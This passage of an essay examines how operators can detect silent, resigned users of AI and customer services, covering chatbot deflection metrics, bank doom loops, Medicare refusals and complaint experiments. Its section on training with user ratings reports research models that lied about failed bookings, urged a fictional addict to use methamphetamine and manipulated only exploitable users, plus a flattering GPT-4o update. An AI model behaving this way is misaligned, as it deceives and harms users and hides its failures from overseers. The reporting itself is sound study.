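The other 92 per cent of messages either seemed neutral or opened a conversation, and so had no earlier reply to react to. A developer who no longer expects the assistant to improve could also write neutral messages. Developers whose messages were more negative in one month were slightly less likely to return in the next, with a correlation of 0.15. The sample excluded anyone who had made ten or fewer requests, including people who had tried the assistant a few times and given up.

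### Behaviour and customers' ratings

People who write nothing may still scroll, click and search again. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used this behaviour to predict satisfaction with AI overviews, the generated summaries that some search engines show above their results. Their larger dataset had 6,589 searches on an unnamed company's search engine, with users' ratings from a pop-up questionnaire.

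A click is hard to interpret because someone who reads an overview and then spends a minute on a website may be looking for what the overview left out, or the overview may have made her curious about something else. Wang and colleagues had a language model consider each action together with the search, the overview and the page the person opened before predicting a rating from 1 to 5. They also used reinforcement learning to reward accurate predictions and good interpretations of the most influential actions.

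On searches held back for testing, the predictions had a correlation of about 0.46 with users' ratings, which means they accounted for about a fifth of the variation. The best older method had a correlation of 0.41. The average error of the predictions was 1.1 points on the five-point scale. Adding data on users' behaviour raised the correlation for an untrained version of the method from 0.35 to 0.41. But everyone in the larger dataset had answered the questionnaire, so the results may not apply to people who close it.

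*Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (Hong and Potteiger, 2026) reports the test closest to the shop's situation. Hong and Potteiger's company makes the software they used. GPT-4.1 read 8,880 customer-service conversations at a consumer-goods firm and estimated each customer's satisfaction from 1 to 5. Customers had rated only 6 per cent of the conversations. For 385 rated chats, GPT-4.1's estimates correlated with the customers' ratings at 0.65.

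Hong and Potteiger read all 83 rated chats in which GPT-4.1's estimate of the customer's rating was off by at least two points. The estimate was too high in 39 of them. In 23 of those, the assistant was fluent and polite but hadn't finished what the customer came for. One customer asked where to buy a product, got other guidance and gave a rating of 1, where GPT-4.1 had predicted 4. In most of the chats where the estimate was too low, the problem remained unsolved, but the customer was happy that somebody had taken down the details or passed the case on.

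GPT-4.1 gave the conversations without ratings an average of 2.91, compared with 3.62 for those with ratings. If these estimates are right, customers who don't give ratings are less satisfied than those who do. But Hong and Potteiger could check the estimates only against customers who had given a rating, and they acknowledge that GPT-4.1 might behave differently on the rest.

Detectors can still help an operator find faults. In *Exploring User Dissatisfaction*, Mahato, Kumar and colleagues (2024) used one to find conversations in which users of a smartphone assistant seemed unhappy. They sorted these by cause and used them to retrain the assistant. Its task completion rate rose from 83.1 to 92.6 per cent in under two years. For this purpose, a detector can miss some unhappy users as long as it finds enough examples of each fault.

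### The missing label

None of these studies recorded whether users thought objecting would help, so their labels can at best separate satisfied users from dissatisfied ones. That would be enough if the shop meant to trace every unhappy customer's payment anyway. Otherwise it would need to know why each customer had kept quiet, because someone who is resigned needs different help from someone who is frightened or in a hurry.

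Researchers could create the missing label for unspoken dissatisfaction by questioning a random sample of users just after their conversations end, including those who simply closed the window. They would ask whether the last answer met the person's need, whether it mattered, and what would have happened if they had objected. The answers would distinguish resigned users from frightened, indifferent and satisfied ones. Asking earlier would invite complaints from the users whose silence the researchers want to study.

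The dataset would also need each person's earlier conversations, because Tom's resignation shows mainly when his third chat is compared with his first. A later check of what happened, such as whether the refund arrived, would identify people like Ines. The dataset would have to be far larger than Saito and colleagues' 107 conversations. If 5 per cent of silent users are resigned, researchers would need to complete interviews with about 4,000 of them to collect 200 examples, and would have to work hard to reach those who ignore surveys.

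They should then score detectors only on users who wrote nothing critical, because open complaints are easier to find and would inflate the result. No user should appear in both the training and the test data. A detector should also outperform a simple rule, such as flagging anyone who has asked about the same order before, because otherwise the shop could use the rule instead.

### Language, privacy and the law

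A detector that works in English may fail in other languages. Saito and colleagues repeated their anomaly test with 20 Polish, 6 Spanish and 26 Japanese conversations. Including the previous message made little difference in Polish and slightly worsened the scores in Japanese. In Spanish, it helped with one method of converting text into numbers and hurt with another. One Polish user repeated a request almost word for word because the answer had been disappointing. A Japanese user told ChatGPT that it had misunderstood but had not marked the reply as dissatisfying.

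These differences may not be cultural, because the test used so few conversations and a slightly different method from the English test. But an operator shouldn't assume that an English detector will work for its Polish customers. If the detector misses their dissatisfaction, they will get fewer offers of help and will look more contented in the records than they are.

Detection also intrudes on privacy. To notice that Tom has given up, the shop has to keep his chats, link them to one person and infer a state of mind he chose not to share. It could then use that inference against him. A company with a reliable detector of resignation could identify the customers who would neither leave nor complain. In the bank example, the bank could safely withdraw its telephone line from them.

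The European Union's AI Act regulates emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. Under guidelines the European Commission published in 2025, this definition covers analysis of how a person types but not sentiment analysis of written text. The shop can therefore analyse the wording of Tom's messages without being subject to these rules. If it analysed his tone of voice on the phone, it would have to tell him, and the Act would class the system as high-risk.

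The Act also bans inferring emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the Commission's guidelines limit it to inferences from such data. On that reading, an employer may not use webcams to find out which staff are fed up with an AI help desk, but the ban doesn't stop it from analysing what they type.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, also covers typed messages. It applies to information about an identifiable person, which can include a guess about their feelings. The shop needs a legal basis to record in Tom's file that he has probably given up complaining, and Tom can generally ask to see the entry.

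## Deployed services: what happens when few complaints becomes the goal

A shop that could detect resignation perfectly would still need a reason to do so. If its managers' bonuses depend on keeping customers away from human staff, Tom's "ok, thanks" helps their figures, and finding out what he meant can only make those figures worse.

Repairing faults reduces complaints. An operator or a training process can also reduce them by blocking them, wearing people down until they stop trying, or pleasing people so that they don't want to complain even when the service has let them down. People who have been blocked or worn down may become resigned. Pleased users aren't resigned because they aren't dissatisfied, though some would be dissatisfied if they knew what Ines doesn't know. There are signs that deployed services block, wear down and please users in these ways, but seldom evidence that anybody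 planned it.

### Containment and deflection

Companies often judge a customer-service bot by how few customers reach a person. Calabrio's *Demystifying chatbot containment rates with analytics* defines a chat as "contained" when the customer solves the problem without a transfer to a human agent. The containment rate, which many companies call the deflection rate, is the share of chats that meet this definition. A company can easily tell whether a transfer took place, but not whether the customer solved the problem, so some versions of the measure check only for the transfer.

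Microsoft's *Bot dashboard*, a guide to its customer-service reports, counts a conversation as deflected if the AI agent resolves it or the user abandons it. Every conversation is therefore either deflected or escalated to a person. An earlier version of the guide described deflected conversations as ones the agent had resolved, so a manager who learned the term then may not realise that the figure includes people who gave up. Microsoft also notes that only some organisations take abandoned chats into account when they define deflection.

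Suppose a bot handles 1,000 chats a week, and the company then hides the button for reaching a person.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Customer confirms that the problem is solved | 350 | 350 |
| Bot answers and the customer says nothing more | 250 | 250 |
| Customer abandons the chat midway | 150 | 300 |
| Bot transfers the customer to a person | 250 | 100 |
| Deflection rate | 75% | 90% |

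The bot solves no more problems than before, but deflection rises by 15 points because 150 customers who would have reached a person now leave instead. Microsoft's dashboard lists abandoned sessions separately, so a manager could spot the change, but a manager whose only target is deflection has little reason to look.

A chat can count as resolved even when the customer asked for a person. Intercom doesn't usually charge for such chats, but Sher, in *Fin AI Agent outcomes*, describes an exception for operators who have Fin collect information before a handover. If the customer stops replying without supplying it, Intercom marks the conversation as resolved and charges for it. If Tom asked for a person and then closed the window when Fin requested an order number he had already typed twice, the operator's record would show a resolution.

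Sher advises operators to set rules that transfer frustrated customers to a person sooner. Operators have some reason to do this because they pay for each false resolution, but a few minutes of a human agent's time probably costs more.

### Bank chatbots

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which collects complaints about banks and lenders, reviewed the industry's chatbots in June 2023. About 37 per cent of Americans had used a bank's chatbot the year before, and the ten largest commercial banks all had one. In *Chatbots in consumer finance*, the CFPB accepted that bots may be useful for basic questions, but found that they became less effective as problems grew more complex.

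Customers described what the CFPB called "doom loops", in which a bot repeats unhelpful answers and offers no way to reach a person. One customer tried to pay a credit-card bill on the day it was due, got stuck in a loop with the virtual assistant, and expected a late fee. Another wanted to dispute a transaction. A chat agent promised a credit within 48 hours, but it never came. The same thing happened with a second agent, and the customer was now talking to a third, "who I have no doubt will fail in the same way". The complaint doesn't make clear whether these agents were software or people following a script.

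That customer expected as little from the bank as Tom expects from the shop, but still complained to a regulator. The CFPB could quote only people who hadn't given up on every channel. Their complaints show that doom loops exist, but not how common they are or how many other customers paid the late fee and said nothing. PBS reported that the CFPB also found that older customers and those whose first language isn't English may end up in a loop, unable to reach a person. If those customers also find it harder to write to a regulator, the complaints will understate their share of the problem.

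Banks have a financial reason to put up with some of this, since the CFPB cites an estimate that a chatbot saves about $0.70 per interaction. The agency also suggests that some firms may deliberately choose software over people because software is less likely to waive a fee. It doesn't show that any particular bank set out to trap its customers, and a badly designed bot would produce the same complaints.

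Most of the bots in the review followed fixed rules or looked for keywords. A current language model would understand what the customer with the disputed transaction wanted and could explain the problem more fluently, but it couldn't open a dispute unless the bank allowed it to.

### Klarna's assistant

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, published much more favourable figures in February 2024. In its first month, an assistant built with OpenAI held 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer-service chats. Klarna said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents. Customers rated it about as highly as human staff and resolved their problems in under two minutes, down from eleven. Repeat enquiries fell by 25 per cent.

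The fall in repeat enquiries is better evidence than a containment rate, because many people whose problem remains will ask again. Some people may still have stopped asking because, like Tom, they had given up. The good ratings make that less likely, at least among customers who gave one. The assistant may also have handled easier problems than human staff did, in which case equal ratings would overstate its relative performance. Even so, it would be hard to explain 2.3 million conversations and ratings like these if the assistant weren't solving a great many problems.

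In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost when organising its customer service, and that this had lowered quality. Klarna was hiring again so that customers could always reach a person. It kept the assistant, and by November 2025 estimated that it was doing the work of 853 full-time agents.

Siemiatkowski didn't say that customers had become resigned, and he gave no figures for the loss of quality. But readers of the 2024 announcement had no reason to expect his admission, because speed, ratings and repeat enquiries had all looked good.

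### Refusals that patients don't appeal

Few people appeal when an American health insurer refuses to pay for treatment. Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to traditional Medicare, the government's insurance mainly for people over 65. They usually require prior authorisation for expensive care, meaning the insurer must approve it in advance. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) reports that patients or their doctors appealed about one refusal in nine, and that four out of five of those appeals succeeded at least in part.

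In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) published a closer look at short stays in skilled nursing facilities for people recovering from an illness, injury or operation. The report, *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials*, covers 19 insurers in June 2024.

| | All services, 2024 | Admission to a skilled nursing facility, June 2024 |
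|---|---|---|
| Requests that insurers refused | 7.7% | 12% |
| Refusals that patients or doctors appealed | 11.5% | 18% |
| Appealed refusals that insurers overturned | 80.7% | 95% |

Half of the nursing-facility requests went through naviHealth, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth that also works for other insurers. naviHealth refused 14 per cent, and the insurers reversed 97 per cent of its refusals on appeal. UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 per cent of its own refusals, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*.

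It is tempting to conclude that about 95 per cent of all the refusals were wrong. But people choose which refusals to appeal. Let *a* be the share of refusals that someone appeals, *o* the share of those that turn out to be wrong, and *u* the share of wrong refusals among those nobody appeals. Then

share of all refusals that were wrong = *a* × *o* + (1 − *a*) × *u*.

Of every 1,000 nursing-facility refusals, patients or doctors appealed 180 and won 171. Even if every appeal was decided correctly, the share of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 17 per cent, if none of the 820 unappealed refusals was wrong, to 99 per cent, if all of them were. Appeals alone can't narrow this range because they provide no information about the refusals that nobody appealed.

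Doctors presumably appeal when the case is strong, which would make *u* lower than *o*. But a patient who is very ill or has no family nearby may have a strong case and nobody to argue it. *o* is uncertain too. KFF points out that some requests may have been correctly refused because they lacked a document, then correctly approved when the doctor supplied it on appeal.

Insurers don't give in to everyone who appeals, however. HHS OIG's companion report, *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, found that insurers overturned only 36 and 43 per cent of appealed refusals for two other kinds of care after a hospital stay. HHS OIG concluded from the 95 per cent only that insurers had refused some patients care they needed, and that this raised concerns about the refusals nobody had appealed.

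### A random sample of refusals

Estimating how many refusals are wrong requires a sample that doesn't depend on who appealed. For an earlier review, HHS OIG (2022) drew a stratified random sample of 250 refusals that 15 of the largest insurers had issued in the first week of June 2019, and had experts examine the case files. They found that 13 per cent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. HHS OIG attributed these refusals to insurers applying their own clinical criteria, asking for documents they didn't need, and making errors, some by hand and some through faulty systems.

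In the same year, 2019, people appealed 7.5 per cent of refusals and won a little over 80 per cent of those appeals. For every 1,000 refusals, that is 75 appeals and about 60 reversals, while the inspector general's sample implies 130 wrong refusals. If all 60 reversals corrected wrong refusals, about 70 wrong refusals remain among the 925 that nobody appealed, and *u* is about 8 per cent. If every reversal was instead due to new documents, all 130 wrong refusals could be among the 925, and *u* would be 14 per cent.

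On these assumptions, the error rate among unappealed refusals would be far below the 80 per cent that the appeals seem to suggest. But so few people appealed that the unchallenged wrong refusals would still outnumber the ones that insurers reversed.

The estimate is rough. ThinkAdvisor's *Medicare Advantage Plans Hit Back at Report on Coverage Denials* (2022) gives the underlying count as 33 of 247 refusals. If those 247 were a simple random sample, the true share could easily lie between 9 and 18 per cent. The sample also came from one week and covered every kind of service, so the estimate can't be applied to nursing facilities in 2024, where reversals on appeal alone came to 17 per cent of all refusals. A new random sample of those refusals would also cover the ones that nobody appealed.

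Insurers' representatives object to both reviews. In 2022 their trade association, AHIP, stressed that plans had approved 95 per cent of requests in 2018. According to MedCity News (2026), AHIP said the 2026 reports ignored wide variations in the cost and quality of nursing facilities. The Better Medicare Alliance, which campaigns for the private plans, called the data outdated. It said that plans had since dropped prior authorisation for many services, cutting requests in Medicare Advantage by more than 15 per cent.

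Neither review asked patients why they hadn't appealed. Some may have thought an appeal was useless. If their cases resembled the ones that people did appeal, most of those who thought this after being refused a nursing-facility place would have underestimated *p*, the chance of success. Others may not have known they could appeal, may have been too ill, or may have preferred to recover at home. Appeal rates are also low outside private insurance. In traditional Medicare, which requires prior authorisation for only a few services, people appealed 6.4 per cent of refusals in 2022 and won 28.7 per cent of those appeals.

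### The nH Predict lawsuit

In November 2023, the families of former patients accused UnitedHealth of relying on people not to appeal. Their lawsuit concerns nH Predict, a naviHealth program that predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing them with about six million others. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026) recounts the case of Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old who had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

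According to Potter, a prominent critic of the insurance industry, the central allegation is that UnitedHealth knew that about 90 per cent of these refusals were overturned on appeal, but that only about 0.2 per cent of patients appealed. At those rates, 20 out of 10,000 patients would appeal, 18 would win, and the company would keep whatever it had withheld from the rest.

The often-quoted "90% error rate" for the algorithm comes from the lawsuit. Like the inspector general's 95 per cent, it is an overturn rate among people who appealed, so it doesn't measure errors among the other patients. The two sources also cover different decisions. HHS OIG counted refusals to admit patients to a nursing facility, while the lawsuit is about patients whose stays UnitedHealth allegedly cut short.

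UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. A spokesperson for its subsidiary Optum told Becker's that the tool is a guide for telling families and carers what help a patient may need (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The spokesperson said that staff base decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan, and that the lawsuit has no merit.

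Staff may have had less freedom than the word "guide" suggests. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Minnesota judge*, the health news site STAT reported that staff had a goal, set out in internal documents, of keeping stays within 1 per cent of the length the algorithm projected. No court has yet decided whether this took the decision away from doctors.

The judge dismissed several of the families' claims because federal law overrides them, but let their contract claims go ahead. According to UnitedHealth's plan documents, clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, but the families say an algorithm made them instead. The case could therefore end without a finding on how many refusals were wrong or whether UnitedHealth counted on patients' silence.

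*Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) may lead to better evidence. It requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents about how nH Predict works, whether the tool was designed to replace physicians' judgment, what savings UnitedHealth expected, and how the company rewarded the staff who recommended care. UnitedHealth doesn't have to hand over the source code or the data behind the tool.

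The order also cites a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth started using both at the same time, the increase can't be attributed to nH Predict. NaviHealth has told the court that it doesn't use nH Predict for long-term acute care hospitals or inpatient rehabilitation. Yet in the inspector general's data, it refused 73 per cent of requests for the former and 68 per cent for the latter, so it can evidently refuse most requests without nH Predict.

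Investigators also found that UnitedHealth had sought to use machine learning to flag cases likely to lead to an appeal. A company could use such flags to send doubtful refusals to a second reviewer, or to learn which people it can safely refuse, as the bank in Clark, Golder and Golder's game would. The finding alone doesn't show which purpose UnitedHealth had in mind.

In May 2026 the court postponed the deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the families may sue on behalf of all affected patients (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*). By August the two sides were arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence against the claim that customers had overpaid for their insurance (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

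### Training on users' approval

An insurer's managers can at least see that they are refusing care, but a model can learn during training to avoid complaints without anyone choosing the method. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained small language models to earn good ratings from simulated users.

In one of their tests, the model helped people book travel through a system that sometimes failed. It learned to claim that failed bookings had gone through, because users rated it before finding out. These users were in Ines's position. In simulated therapy chats, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in users who would rate it well for doing so. It told one fictional recovering addict to take a little methamphetamine to get through his week.

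When only 2 per cent of the simulated users would reward manipulation, the model learned to recognise them and treated everyone else normally. An operator who tested it on typical users would have found nothing wrong. Extra safety training and automatic filters helped in some tests, but in others the model turned to subtler manipulation. Williams and colleagues built these situations to see whether the problem could arise, so their results don't show how often it arises with real people.

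A milder version reached the public within six months. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that had been trained with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among its reward signals. The model began to flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI started to withdraw the update three days later.

According to OpenAI, several changes had each looked beneficial on their own, including the new signal from users' ratings, better use of ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. Together they probably weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI thought the ratings had probably increased the flattery, since users sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer. It didn't publish a comparison with the same update trained without the ratings, so how much they contributed is unknown.

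Before the release, a few expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's standard tests looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of these results, a decision it later called wrong. The complaints that mattered came from people who posted examples of the flattery in public rather than from the thumbs-down button. OpenAI then promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when users reacted favourably.

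### Ratings and later regret

If people approve of an answer before they learn how it has harmed them, they should give lower ratings when they already know the consequences. Anthropic found partial support for this in a study published in 2026. It looked for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, judgments about what matters, or actions. For example, a user might ask whether her partner is manipulative and get a confident yes, followed by a confrontational message ready to send.

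Claude Opus 4.5 classified about 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. The potential for severe distortion appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Milder forms appeared in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. The rates were highest in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

Anthropic then applied the same classification to conversations that users had rated with a thumb up or down.

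| Kind of distortion | Ratings when the conversation had moderate or severe potential for it | Ratings when the user seemed to have acted on it |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Better than average | Still favourable |
| Value judgments | Better than average | Worse than average |
| Actions | Better than average | Worse than average |

People who had sent a message that Claude drafted for them sometimes came back to say they regretted it. "I should have listened to my intuition," one wrote. Those who had taken on a false belief and acted on it mostly kept believing it and kept giving good ratings because, like Ines, they hadn't noticed the failure.

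The study compared different conversations, not one person's ratings before and after an event. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and Anthropic expects them to pick out unusually good and bad exchanges. Ratings may understate regret, because a user who sent the message, regretted it and never returned would leave only her original thumbs up. The study didn't follow users outside the chat, so it measured the potential for harm and signs of it, not confirmed harm.

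It doesn't show that training on ratings made Claude behave this way either. Anthropic reports that flattery has declined from one generation of its models to the next, yet the share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. One explanation is that better models make fewer plain mistakes, so fewer people send in ratings about mistakes, and personal conversations make up a larger share of those rated. Anthropic can't tell whether the rise came from this, a change in its users, or a change in what they talk about.

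### Blocked, worn down or pleased

When complaints fall, an operator would want to know which of these things has happened, because the remedies differ. Its records contain different clues to each.

| How complaints fell | What the user thinks | What the records may show |
|---|---|---|
| The service blocked them | "I can't get through to anyone" | Requests for a person, followed by an abandoned chat |
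| The service wore people down | "It isn't worth trying again" | Several contacts about one problem, then none, with the problem unsolved |
| The service pleased people against their interests | "That was helpful" | Good ratings, and regret or a bad outcome later |

Blocking doesn't always lead to resignation. The customers who wrote to the CFPB couldn't reach their banks, but they still thought a regulator might listen. Wearing people down takes longer and can follow from blocking, as when somebody gets stuck in the same loop on three evenings and decides not to try on a fourth. The bank that delays a credit and the insurer that asks for a document it doesn't need may both wear people down, whether or not they intend to.

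Tom would say no if asked whether the shop would fix a problem he reported. A user who had just received a flattering answer would probably say yes, so a survey that identifies resigned people by their low expectations would miss her. She may become resigned later, if the advice turns out badly and nobody will help her put it right. Until then, a model that reads her chat has even less evidence than it has with Tom, because her earlier conversations contain no failed attempts to complain.

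## Interventions: who speaks up when complaining or leaving gets easier

An operator can't see why Tom is quiet, but it can change his circumstances and watch what he does. If he is quiet because he thinks complaining is useless, he should speak up once complaints start to work. If he stays only because he has nowhere else to shop, he should leave once another shop is available. Maria should behave much as before in either case.

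Making complaints easier is different from making them work, though. In their study of street repairs, Sjoberg, Mellon and Peixoto, in *The Effect of Bureaucratic Responsiveness on Citizen Participation*, use a simple formula for the reward a person expects from taking part. With *p* as the chance of success, *c* as the trouble of complaining and *B* as what success would be worth, it is

expected reward = *p* × *B* − *c*,

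and a person complains if the result is above zero. Suppose a complaint takes $2 worth of a customer's time. Tom is owed $100 but thinks he has a 1 per cent chance of getting it by complaining. Paul is owed ninety cents and, having never tried, puts his chance at 50 per cent.

| | Expected reward now | If complaining costs only 10 cents | If customers know that 90 per cent of complaints succeed |
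|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | −$1.00 | $0.90 | $88.00 |
| Paul | −$1.55 | $0.35 | −$1.19 |
| Maria | −$2.00 | −$0.10 | −$2.00 |
| Ines | −$2.00 | −$0.10 | −$2.00 |

If the shop makes its complaint form easier to use, Tom and Paul both complain. If the shop keeps the old form but becomes known for solving problems, only Tom complains. Ines behaves like Maria in both cases, because she doesn't know she has anything to gain.

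### Street repairs in Britain

FixMyStreet is a UK website that forwards people's reports of potholes, broken streetlights and similar problems to the local council. Sjoberg and colleagues studied 399,364 reports that 154,957 people sent between 2007 and 2013. At least half of these people sent only one report.

Sjoberg and colleagues tested whether people were more likely to report again if their first report had led to a repair. In the raw data, 24.1 per cent of those with a recorded repair reported again, compared with 13.6 per cent of the rest. But users recorded most of the repairs themselves, and someone who returns to the site to do that is probably keen enough to report again anyway. The researchers therefore left out everyone who had marked their own first problem as fixed. They counted a repair only if the council or another user had recorded it within 35 days, then looked for further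 reports during the rest of the year.

On this stricter comparison, they estimated that 18.2 per cent of people would report again after a repair and 11.6 per cent without one, a relative increase of 57 per cent. Out of 1,000 people whose first problem nobody fixed, 884 would stay silent. If the repairs caused the whole difference, fixing the problem would have led 66 of those 884, or about 7 per cent, to report again. The other 818 would have stayed silent anyway, many of them presumably because they had nothing else to report.

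The repairs may not have caused the whole difference. Councils chose what to fix, and a person who writes clear reports may both get more repairs and send more reports. Sjoberg and colleagues treated attaching a photo as a sign of commitment. When they controlled for this and for the type of problem, the difference hardly changed, but they acknowledge that they can't strictly estimate cause and effect. A repair also made about the same difference to people who had attached a photo as to those who hadn't, so there is no sign that it mattered more to the less committed.

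### Broken pavements in Buenos Aires

For the working paper *Broken Cities*, Trucco (2017) persuaded the city of Buenos Aires to choose at random which broken pavements to repair. She started with 1,096 unresolved complaints, each from a different person and about a different block. The city moved 509 to the front of the queue and left the other 587 waiting. It carried out 91 per cent of the planned repairs between September 2015 and January 2016.

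Over the next month, complaints about other problems on the chosen blocks and their neighbours rose by about 20 per cent. They didn't dip afterwards, so people hadn't just brought forward complaints they would have made later. Complaints about pavements and trees, which the city had been slowest to deal with, each rose by roughly 60 per cent. Complaints about streetlights, roads and rubbish didn't rise.

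Most of the extra complaints came from people who hadn't complained since at least January 2013, when the city's data began to identify callers. So at least some of the people who had been silent had problems they cared enough about to report. A manager whose target was fewer complaints would have counted the repairs as a failure.

The people who had made the original complaints, by contrast, didn't ask for more new work than before as a group, though some complained about the quality of the repair. They are more like Tom than their neighbours are, since they had already complained and had waited nine months on average. Sjoberg and colleagues counted only repairs made within 35 days, which may be why their successful reporters came back and Trucco's didn't. Trucco also found that slower repairs prompted fewer new complaints, with no clear effect when the repair took more than eight months.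 Perhaps a success that comes so late does little to raise *p*. The original complainants may also have had nothing else to report.

Trucco used city records from 2012 and 2013 to test whether workmen on a street simply remind residents of other things that need fixing. Complaints didn't increase near places where gas, water and electricity companies had dug up the pavement, or near repairs that city officials had ordered themselves. They did increase near repairs that residents had asked for. Trucco concludes that people had learned that the city responds to requests. This part of her evidence isn't experimental, and it's unclear how a passer-by could tell who had asked for a repair, unless neighbours talk to each other. Some of the new complainants may also have previously been unaware that they could complain, rather than resigned.

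Trucco argues that silence persists because complaints and repairs depend on each other. People complain more when they expect a repair, and in her model the city repairs more when more people complain, because it would lose more support by ignoring them. A neighbourhood can therefore settle into having many complaints and many repairs, or few of both. A small burst of repairs raises complaints for a while before both fall back, but a large enough burst could move a neighbourhood from few of both to many. If the same is true of customers, a shop that clears its backlog once and then goes back to ignoring people will soon get as few complaints as before.

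### Students who would pay to leave TikTok together

Exit is harder to test because few operators will help their customers leave. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) asked American college students how much money they would want for giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks.

Each student chose repeatedly between keeping her account and deactivating it for a stated sum, until the researchers knew to within $20 the least she would accept. They told her that a computer would draw an offer at random. If the offer was at least her minimum and she was the student selected at her university, she would deactivate her account and receive the full offer. These rules give her a reason to state her true minimum. Suppose a month of TikTok is worth $50 to her. If she demands $90 and the computer offers $70, she misses a $20 gain. If she says she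 would accept $30 and the computer offers $40, she gives up her account for $10 less than it is worth.

The researchers then described a larger study in which all participating students at her university might leave the platform. They asked how much she would need to be paid to leave if the others were also asked to leave. Finally, they asked whether she would choose to have everyone, including herself, deactivate their accounts, and how much she would pay or need to be paid for that.

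| | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment wanted for leaving alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment wanted if the others had also been asked to leave | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to leave | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay for everyone to leave | 60% | 46% |

More than 90 per cent of the TikTok users wanted money to leave on their own, but that doesn't prove they valued the service, since most of them would have paid to be rid of it if the others left too. On average, a month in which all the participants used TikTok was worth $24 less to these students than a month in which none did. Being the only one to leave would have cost them another $55, making them $79 worse off than if nobody used it, so they stayed. When Bursztyn and colleagues asked users who would prefer a world without the platform why they were still on it, the most common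 reason was fear of missing out.

Users of navigation apps such as Google Maps answered the same questions. On average, they wanted to be paid to give up the apps even if everyone else would lose them too. The students' answers about TikTok and Instagram therefore weren't just caused by the method or a general dislike of technology companies.

The percentages may not apply to all students. Only 57 per cent of the TikTok users and 46 per cent of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and people who would like to leave were probably more willing. The mass deactivation never took place, because the researchers didn't recruit the required two thirds of students at any university. Participants in the Instagram survey had, on average, given it a 45 per cent chance of happening. When the researchers asked whether users would prefer a world without the platform, 57 per cent of Instagram users said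 yes. Only 33 per cent of TikTok users did, fewer than the 60 per cent who would have paid.

These students aren't resigned in quite the way Tom is, since TikTok hadn't failed them and they could delete it whenever they liked. But an operator that counts their daily visits as satisfaction is making a similar mistake. The visits show that the students prefer using the platform to being the only one who doesn't, not that they are glad it exists. Some users of AI may be in the same position, such as a student who uses a chatbot for her essays because she thinks all her classmates do. Tom isn't, because he loses nothing if other people keep shopping at the same place. If the shop offered him an easy way to leave, his choice would be better evidence of what he thinks of the service itself.

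### Patients with and without another doctor

James and John (2021), in *Testing Hirschman's exit, voice, and loyalty model*, examined whether having somewhere else to go affects people's willingness to complain. They asked 1,528 British adults to imagine that their family doctor's practice had declined sharply after years of outstanding service. Participants were randomly told that there were zero, one or four other practices within five miles. They then rated how likely they would be to complain, alone or with other patients.

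The number of alternatives made no detectable difference to complaining. Hirschman's original argument implies that people with nowhere to go complain more, and the game by Clark, Golder and Golder implies that they don't complain. The results support neither prediction. People with more alternatives didn't think complaining was more likely to work, either.

James and John don't think this refutes Hirschman. Their participants were imagining a bad doctor, and may have thought of the choices they had in real life rather than the ones in the story. Still, the experiment gives little support to the effect of exit on voice, which is tidy in theory and plausible in the East German case.

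The second part of the experiment had a much clearer result. James and John told a random half of the participants that the practice had admitted the decline and was working to fix it. These people rated their satisfaction 3.30 points higher on a scale from 0 to 10. Among those who had an alternative, the reply also reduced the intention to leave by 1.13 points.

The practice had promised to improve, but nothing in the story showed that it had. An AI agent can send every customer a sincere-sounding apology within a second, and this result suggests that their ratings would rise and fewer would plan to leave, at least until they found out whether the promise was kept. An operator that wants to know whether its replies help has to check whether the problem was fixed as well as how people felt about the reply.

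### Four checks for an AI service

The simplest check is for the shop to take a random sample of chats that ended without a complaint and have staff compare each answer with the order and payment records. Inspectors of Medicare refusals did the same kind of audit when they stopped relying on appeals. An audit finds the failures that affected both Tom and Ines, but it can't show which of them had noticed.

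Following up after two weeks, as with Ines's refund, also catches failures that happen after the chat. The shop can check its payment system first and ask only the customers whose refunds it can't confirm.

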